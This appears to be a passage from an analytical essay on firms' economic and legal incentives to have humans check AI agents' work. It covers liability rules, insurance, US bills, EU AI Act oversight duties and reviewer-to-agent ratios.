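Competition can also push a careful firm to check less. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, a rival that skips a $5 check can charge $5 less. Catalini and colleagues expect this pressure to shift firms towards deploying agents without verifying their work, as agents take on longer tasks that are harder to check. The pressure should be weaker where customers can test the product before they pay, or where they buy regularly from the same firm and remember its mistakes.

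In some work, a firm can benefit from its own errors. If an agent wrongly rejects a $500 insurance claim, the insurer keeps the $500 unless the customer appeals and wins. If one customer in ten does, the insurer gains an average of $450 from each wrong rejection, before the cost of handling appeals and any penalty. If an agent wrongly pays a $500 claim, the insurer loses $500. An insurer that considered only these gains and losses would have its staff check the payments but not the rejections.

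### Reputation, insurance and the courts

Damage to its reputation can make the firm's loss from an error larger than the customer's. If one error in ten becomes public and each of those costs the firm $5,000 in lost business, the firm loses an average of $500 per error. If it also bears half of the original loss, its total loss is $750 per error, and a check at an error rate of 2% saves it $10.50 on average. The firms that publicly reversed their staff cuts were mostly under this pressure, since their customers could see the problem. Reputation gives a firm no reason to prevent errors that nobody traces to it.

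Insurance can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to check. If a policy covers the firm's losses at the same premium whatever the firm does, the firm saves nothing by checking. An insurer could restore the incentive by giving a discount for checking, but it would have no reason to give a discount larger than its own savings. In the second row of the table, the insurer saves $3.50 per check, because it pays only the losses for which the firm is responsible. Insurance can't give a firm a reason to prevent harm for which nobody can claim.

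The law decides much of that responsibility. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe three ways in which a US firm might be liable for harm done by its agents:

- negligent selection, if it took too little care in choosing the agent;
- negligent supervision, if it failed to take reasonable care in monitoring or controlling the agent;
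- vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for harm its employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful.

How far these rules apply to AI is unsettled, because they presuppose an agent that can consent to the relationship, and courts may instead treat AI as a product and hold its maker liable. Gabison and Xian note that the supervision the law expects depends on context.

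American judges sometimes decide whether care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. This is the checking rule without *f*. If every victim sued and courts knew *d*, *e* and *L*, a firm that skipped a $5 check that prevents $7 in expected losses would have to pay the full $500 for each error, so it would choose to check. But few people sue over $500, and many never learn that an error caused their loss. If only one victim in four recovers the money, and the firm has no other losses, the $5 check saves it only $1.75. A court would also need to know the error rate, which the firm may never have measured.

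### US proposals aim at developers

Several proposals in Congress would change who pays. The SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. As of 4 December 2026, neither it nor any rival federal bill was law. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care for AI firms (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

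These proposals would do little directly about a firm that has too few reviewers. An earlier federal draft did not directly cover most deployers, the firms that use AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Developers are better placed than deployers to prevent errors in the model itself. But the insurance office decides how many people check its claims, and it would have less reason to employ those reviewers if its customers sued the developer instead of the office. Developers might respond by requiring minimum supervision in their contracts or charging careless deployers more.

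The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in a model state bill that AI developers' contracts with businesses routinely disclaim liability and shift it to those businesses. Such contracts give developers less reason to build safe models, but give their customers more reason to check the agents' work.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU regulates oversight directly, but only for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. One group is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The other is AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

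An agent that sifts job applications is high-risk, but most coding and customer-service agents are not. For private insurers, the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so an agent that only settles claims would probably fall outside it. A firm can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

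Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, under which overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
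- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with existing rules on their internal governance. A firm that builds its own agent to sift job applications may also count as a provider, in which case it has both sets of duties.

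Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a general minimum number of overseers, a minimum time per decision or a maximum workload, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Article 14 sets a number only for biometric identification systems, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. It doesn't limit how many matches each person may review. A regulator could still argue that a reviewer with a second or two for each case lacks the "necessary support", but the text doesn't settle the point.

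These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union adopted changes that postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The changes kept the oversight requirements but softened a separate duty to train staff, so that firms must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

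### The case against fixed ratios

Some fields limit how much one person can supervise. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays an anaesthesiologist for directing up to four operations at once. The doctor must examine each patient beforehand, take part in the most demanding stages and stay available for emergencies. If the doctor directs a fifth operation at the same time, Medicare pays a lower rate. This gives hospitals a financial reason to respect the limit, and an auditor can check compliance from the operating schedule.

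A similar limit for AI agents would have the same attraction, because an inspector can count reviewers far more easily than judge how alert they are. But the amount of work per agent is less standard than the amount per operation, so a firm limited to 20 agents per supervisor could give each agent ten times as much work.

A limit on outputs per reviewer would be harder to evade, but the right limit varies too much. If the law required the insurance office to check every claim, society would gain $2 a claim when 2% were wrong and lose $3.25 a claim when 0.5% were. The office would also have little reason to improve its agents or buy better automated tests, since neither would let it employ fewer reviewers. And a firm could meet the requirement by hiring the cheapest reviewers available, who might catch very few errors.

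Even in anaesthesia, a limit is only a rough guide to safety. In the study by Burns and colleagues, the workload with the most deaths and serious complications was within Medicare's limit. A firm could easily treat such a limit as a target.

Reid and colleagues take a more flexible approach, advising each firm to set its own maximum review load and measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch. Regulators could build on this by requiring firms in sensitive fields to report two figures. The first is the share of planted errors caught, which estimates *d*. The second is the error rate that a thorough check finds in a random sample of agents' work before the usual review, which estimates *e*. Insurers could use these figures to set premiums, and courts could use them to judge whether a firm took reasonable care.

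### Where firms have too little reason

Firms have strong reasons to catch errors that quickly cost them money. A coding agent that brings down its own company's product, or a claims agent that pays too much, mostly harms the firm that runs it. Managers who underestimate such errors can find out cheaply by checking a random sample. Checking 1,000 outputs would take 100 hours and cost $5,000. With the values used here, the check would find about 14 errors if 2% of outputs were wrong, and three or four if 0.5% were.

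The premise that firms lack reason to pay for enough oversight is much stronger when other people bear the loss and rarely learn what caused it, as with wrongly rejected insurance claims or job applications. In such cases, a manager could know the exact error rate and still save money by checking less. The AI Act will cover job applications from December 2027, but probably not ordinary insurance claims.

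Nobody has measured *f* for firms that run agents, so the amount of work of each kind is unknown. Bastani and Cachon's result adds some work in which the firm bears the whole loss but finds it too expensive to keep its reviewers alert. That group should be smaller, because a firm in that position has a strong incentive to try planted errors.
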